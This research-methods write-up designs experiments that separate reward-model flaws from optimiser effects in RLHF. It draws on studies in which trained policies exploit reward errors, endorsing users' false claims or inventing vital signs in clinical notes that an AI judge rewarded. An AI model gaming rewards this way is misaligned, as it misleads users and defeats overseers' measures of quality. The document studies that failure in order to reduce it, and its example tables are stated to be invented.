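The experiment uses one starting policy, preferably one that has not been through RL. The researcher splits the prompts into separate sets for labelling, policy training and testing, and trains every reward model on the same number of comparisons, say 10,000.

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) explains why the numbers should be equal. A reward model trained on a larger dataset would significantly improve PPO, but comparing the result with DPO would be unfair because only PPO would benefit from the extra data. The budget also has to be well above 2,000 comparisons, which is roughly how many Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. Reusing a small dataset is no substitute for a larger one, since training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the gold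 score.

The steps are as follows.

1. Sample two answers from the starting policy to each labelling prompt. Ask people to choose the better one, and train reward model A on their choices.
2. Train a policy against A with RL. Sample pairs of its answers to the same prompts, ask people to compare them, and train reward model B on those comparisons alone.
3. Train reward model C on an equal mix of two kinds of pair. Half are pairs of answers from the RL policy in step 2. For the other half, draw 32 answers from the starting policy, split them into two groups of 16, and ask people to compare the answers that A scores highest in each group.
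4. Freeze A, B and C. Run RL and best-of-n against each, always beginning from the starting policy. This gives six cells.
5. Run rejection-sampling fine-tuning against each reward model as well, which adds three cells.

A is the only reward model that hasn't been trained on optimised answers. B imitates a refit that corrects the mistakes RL exploited, and C gives the mistakes exploited by RL and by best-of-n an equal chance of correction. Results with C may not fall between those with A and B. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* notes that earlier work had left open how training on best-of-n samples affects a reward model.

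All three reward models should start from the same checkpoint, taken from the policy's own lineage. Malik and colleagues saw PPO results drop when the reward model and policy came from different lineages, and such a drop could hide the effect of the labels.

The RL policy in step 2 has to train long enough to exploit A's errors, or B will have nothing new to learn. Sampling from several of the policy's checkpoints also helps, because by the end of training the policy may exploit the same error in nearly every answer, and examples of the other errors would then go unlabelled.

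If the raters are human, they must label A's answers before B's exist, and their standards may change in between. Once all the answers exist, the researcher can shuffle them together, have the same raters label everything in one period, and retrain A on the new labels. This requires another 10,000 comparisons.

### What rejection-sampling fine-tuning adds

RL changes the policy's weights and best-of-n doesn't, so a gap between the two methods could come from changing the weights at all or from the way RL changes them. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning helps to separate these explanations because it changes the weights but selects answers exactly as best-of-n does.

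*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) groups training methods by whether they sample new answers from the current policy, whether they use an answer for more than one update, and whether they push the policy away from bad answers. PPO can do all three. One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws its answers from the starting policy and trains only on the highest-scoring ones. If this fine-tuning matches best-of-n while RL does worse, changing the weights is probably not what makes RL worse. If it does as badly as RL, any training on high-scoring answers may cause the problem.

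### Reading the results

Suppose the researcher measures how often each method's answers endorse a user's false claim, and that 20% of the starting policy's answers do. This figure and the others in this example are invented.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B | Reward model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 16% | 12% | 10% |
| RL | 30% | 13% | 10% |
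| RL minus best-of-16 | +15 points | +1 point | +1 point |

The bottom row gives the optimiser effect under each reward model. The difference across a row gives the signal effect for one method. Replacing A with C lowers the failure rate by 6 points for best-of-16 and by 20 points for RL. The optimiser effect shrinks from 15 points to 1, which is an interaction of 14 points between the method and the reward model.

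In this example, RL does serious harm only under A, which was not trained on labelled RL answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning stays close to best-of-16 under every reward model, so changing the weights isn't enough to cause the harm. Someone using a refitting pipeline might compare RL under B (13%) with best-of-16 under A (15%). RL would then appear 2 points better, although it is worse than best-of-16 under every reward model in the table.

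Other results would support other explanations. If RL had failed in 25%, 22% and 19% of answers, the optimiser effect would be 10 points in every column, and refitting would not remove it. If the three methods failed equally often under each reward model, but the rate differed between reward models, there would be only a signal effect. If all nine rates were near 30%, the raters' choices would be the first thing to check, since all three reward models learned from them.

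An interaction can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose that replacing one reward model with another cuts best-of-n's failure rate from 15% to 5% and RL's from 30% to 11%. The gap between them falls from 15 points to 6, but RL's odds of failure are about 2.4 times best-of-n's under both reward models. The researcher should therefore choose between points and odds before seeing the results. If RL is worse than best-of-n under one reward model and better under the other, the interaction appears in both units.

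### Published studies that fill some of the cells

Malik and colleagues come closest to crossing optimisation methods with reward models, and they found an interaction between the two. Their reward models differed in lineage and training data, but the study did not vary whether an optimised policy had written the answers in that data.

Wolf and colleagues ran something close to the RL cells for A and B. In one variant, they trained the second-round reward model only on the first RL policy's answers and restarted PPO from the supervised policy. They used four random seeds for that variant instead of their usual eight, and had no best-of-n results for any variant.

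*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on where the labels should come from. The researchers kept the optimiser fixed and changed which answers received correct labels. In one experiment, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 58 trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer. It could give only the correct answer or the user's, and it chose the user's 3.1% of the time. An AI judge scored the answers and rewarded agreement with the user. Because there were only two possible answers, the researchers could calculate the ideal RL policy exactly. That policy was wrong 37.7% of the time.

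They then replaced the judge's scores with true labels for a sample of answers and recalculated the policy. With 256 labels on the starting policy's answers, the recalculated policy was still wrong more than 33% of the time, because 97% of the labelled answers were correct. They also tried "envelope" sampling, which draws from the policy optimised against the judge but gives extra weight to its rarer answers. Half of the answers drawn this way were wrong, and labelling 256 of them reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

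This is a large signal effect, but the experiment probably exaggerates it. Each label corrected the score of one answer to one question, whereas a trained reward model could apply what it learned to other questions.

In a second experiment, which used real training, Dandapanthula and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model write clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The AI judge gave high scores to notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, and the researchers trained the model against the new judge with DPO. After training, 19.8% of the model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs when the eight labelled notes came from the starting policy, compared with 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling. The rate before training was 1.6%. These figures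 are averages over three seeds. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, both labelled the notes and judged the results.

Neither experiment included best-of-n, though one could add it to the trivia experiment with arithmetic alone. Under the original judge, best-of-16 would be wrong at most about 40% of the time, so it might do as badly as the ideal RL policy.

### Matching the methods

To compare the methods at several optimisation strengths, the researcher should save RL checkpoints throughout training and calculate best-of-n results for many values of n.

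One pool of drafts is enough for every n. Suppose that there are N drafts for a prompt, ranked by proxy score from 1 (lowest) to N (highest). If someone picks n of them at random, the draft with rank i is the best of the group with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

With four drafts and n = 2, the top-ranked draft wins three of the six possible pairs, the second wins two and the third wins one, so their probabilities of being selected are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Adding the probabilities for the drafts that contain the fault gives the expected failure rate of best-of-2. OpenAI recommends this estimator because it uses the samples more efficiently than repeatedly drawing new groups. The same drafts can be used for A, B and C, since only their ranking changes.

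The researcher then has to decide which RL checkpoint to compare with which n. The invented figures below are for reward model A, with the starting policy's average score set to zero.

| | KL distance | Average score under A | Endorses the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.8 nats | 1.8 | 15% |
| RL, early checkpoint | 1.8 nats | 0.6 | 18% |
| RL, later checkpoint | 20 nats | 1.8 | 30% |

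RL is 3 points worse than best-of-16 at equal KL distance and 15 points worse at equal proxy score, the figure in the earlier table. The gaps differ because PPO moves much further in KL distance than best-of-n for the same rise in proxy score. Matching on proxy score is the better main comparison, for the reasons Gao and colleagues give, but the researcher should report both.

Scores from A, B and C don't share a scale, so the researcher uses n as the common standard instead of a score of 1.8. Under each reward model, they find the RL checkpoint whose average score equals that of best-of-16, then do the same for other values of n, such as 4 and 64. A few extreme scores can distort an average, so the researcher should also check where RL's answers would rank among the starting policy's drafts. For comparison, best-of-16 winners rank at about the 94th percentile on average.

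RL will often move further from the starting policy than best-of-n can. Best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion drafts per prompt to reach a distance of 20 nats. The researcher can still compare the methods over the range that both reach, and report later RL checkpoints separately without attributing the difference to the optimiser. Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning extends the range. In the ideal case, four rounds with n = 16 have the same effect as best-of-65,536, which is about 10 nats from the starting policy. Extrapolating from results at smaller n is riskier. It worked for Gao and colleagues' gold scores, but failure rates may be less predictable.

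### An independent judge

Scores from the three reward models can't show which method is better, because each method is designed to raise them. An independently trained reward model only partly solves this. In Bai and colleagues' split-half test at Anthropic, the second preference model showed when policies had begun to exploit the one used in training, but it couldn't expose errors that both models shared.

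The test covered seven policy sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the researchers scored each policy with preference models of all seven sizes. Larger preference models distinguished more clearly between policies, so a small one would be a poor choice for scoring. But using a larger model doesn't remove errors that both preference models share. If crowdworkers liked flattery, both models would probably learn to reward it, and their scores could rise together while the policy got worse. Using B to score policies trained against A has the same weakness, because the same raters labelled the data for both.

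Preference-model scores also overstated how much crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's final online policies, partly because the training and test conversations differed. Bai and colleagues measured the gap by converting the scores to Elo points, at about 174 Elo points per point of score. It made little difference when they recalculated the Elo points using only which answer in each pair scored higher, ignoring the margin.

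The rest of the gap may come from errors in the preference model, or from summing score leads that aren't additive. If policy X leads Y by two points and Y leads Z by two, X's total lead of four implies that it should beat Z about 98% of the time, but people comparing X with Z directly may choose X less often.

The judge should therefore compare the methods' replies directly with each other, not through a common baseline. Each method should answer the same test prompts, with the same earlier turns if the prompt is a conversation. A separate test can let each method write all its own replies throughout a conversation, to check whether the result holds in ordinary use.

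For a fault such as endorsing false claims, the best judge is a person with an answer key who doesn't know which method produced the answer. For general quality, the researcher needs raters who labelled none of the training data. Asking the original raters also helps to locate the source of the fault. If they prefer answers that contradict the answer key, the fault comes from their preferences, and a more accurate reward model would reproduce it. If they dislike those answers too, the reward model has mispredicted their choices.

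An AI judge is cheaper, but it should come from a different model family and should not have supplied any labels. People should also check a sample of its decisions. The researcher should choose checkpoints by the matching rule before seeing the judge's results. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which is reasonable for finding out what PPO can achieve but would give RL an advantage here.

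### How many prompts and training runs

The number of test prompts depends on the smallest difference that matters. To detect a difference between failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each cell needs about

$$m = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts. For rates of 15% and 20%, this is about 900. Using the same prompts in every cell can reduce the number. If a prompt that makes one method fail tends to make the other fail too, with a correlation of 0.5, about 450 are enough.

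Detecting smaller effects takes far more prompts. Distinguishing 12% from 13% would take about 17,000 per cell, so with 900 the 1-point gap under B in the invented table would be indistinguishable from zero. Interactions are also harder to detect than single gaps. If the rates are 15% and 20% under one reward model and both 15% under another, detecting the 5-point interaction takes about 1,700 prompts per cell.

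These figures ignore variation between training runs. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds can reward different mistakes, and two RL runs against the same reward model can also differ. If failure rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, then with one run per cell, the gap between two cells has a standard error of at least 5.7 points, however many prompts the researcher uses. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about ten runs per cell.

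Using each reward-model seed for both RL and best-of-n removes some of this variation, because a bad seed affects both. The analysis should still treat each training run, not each prompt, as one repetition of the experiment, so testing five runs on 900 prompts each gives five repetitions, not 4,500.

### A version for a small group

A small research group can replace human raters with a large public reward model. Wolf and colleagues provide a workable template, since their policy and proxy reward models all had fewer than half a billion parameters. They tested each policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 PPO steps, which gives enough checkpoints for matching. Their 1,000 comparisons per round are probably too few, so the group should use at least several thousand.

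The group can leave out C and rejection-sampling fine-tuning and keep four cells: RL and best-of-n under A and B. Each seed then requires two reward models and two RL runs. The RL run against A fills one cell and also supplies the answers for training B. The group needs 256,000 short answers to fill both best-of-n cells, with 256 drafts for each of 1,000 test prompts.

If even two RL runs are too many, the group can compare A and B under best-of-n alone. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) uses best-of-n for a similar reason, to separate the reward model's quality from PPO's training problems. The group still needs one RL run to supply B's answers, unless a suitable policy is already public. This version measures the signal effect for best-of-n but not the optimiser effect.

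All of these versions use the large reward model to determine which answers are better, so they can't reveal faults in human judgement. Tests of sycophancy may also mean little for very small policies, which often lack the knowledge to recognise when the user is wrong.

### When a developer releases only the final model

An outsider with access only to a finished assistant can measure how often it flatters users or repeats itself, but can't tell whether RL or the reward model caused these faults. The outsider could train a new reward model on public comparisons and use it for best-of-n with another policy. If the same fault appeared, this would show that it can arise without RL, but not that the developer's reward model gave it higher scores.

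If the developer has also released the starting policy, and the outsider can calculate both models' probabilities, a rough check is possible. For an ideal RL policy $\pi$ trained from starting policy $\pi_0$,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Ranking the starting policy's drafts by the left-hand side therefore ranks them by reward, so the outsider can run best-of-n without having the reward model. But PPO often falls well short of the ideal policy, and this calculation would wrongly attribute any faults that PPO introduced to the reward model.

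Access to the starting policy and the final reward model would be much more useful. Without training anything, the outsider could then run best-of-n under the same reward model as the finished assistant, which is the comparison missing from Anthropic's account of online RL and best-of-64. If the developer also released the labelled comparisons, with a record of which policy wrote each answer, the outsider could train a version of A and measure the signal effect too.
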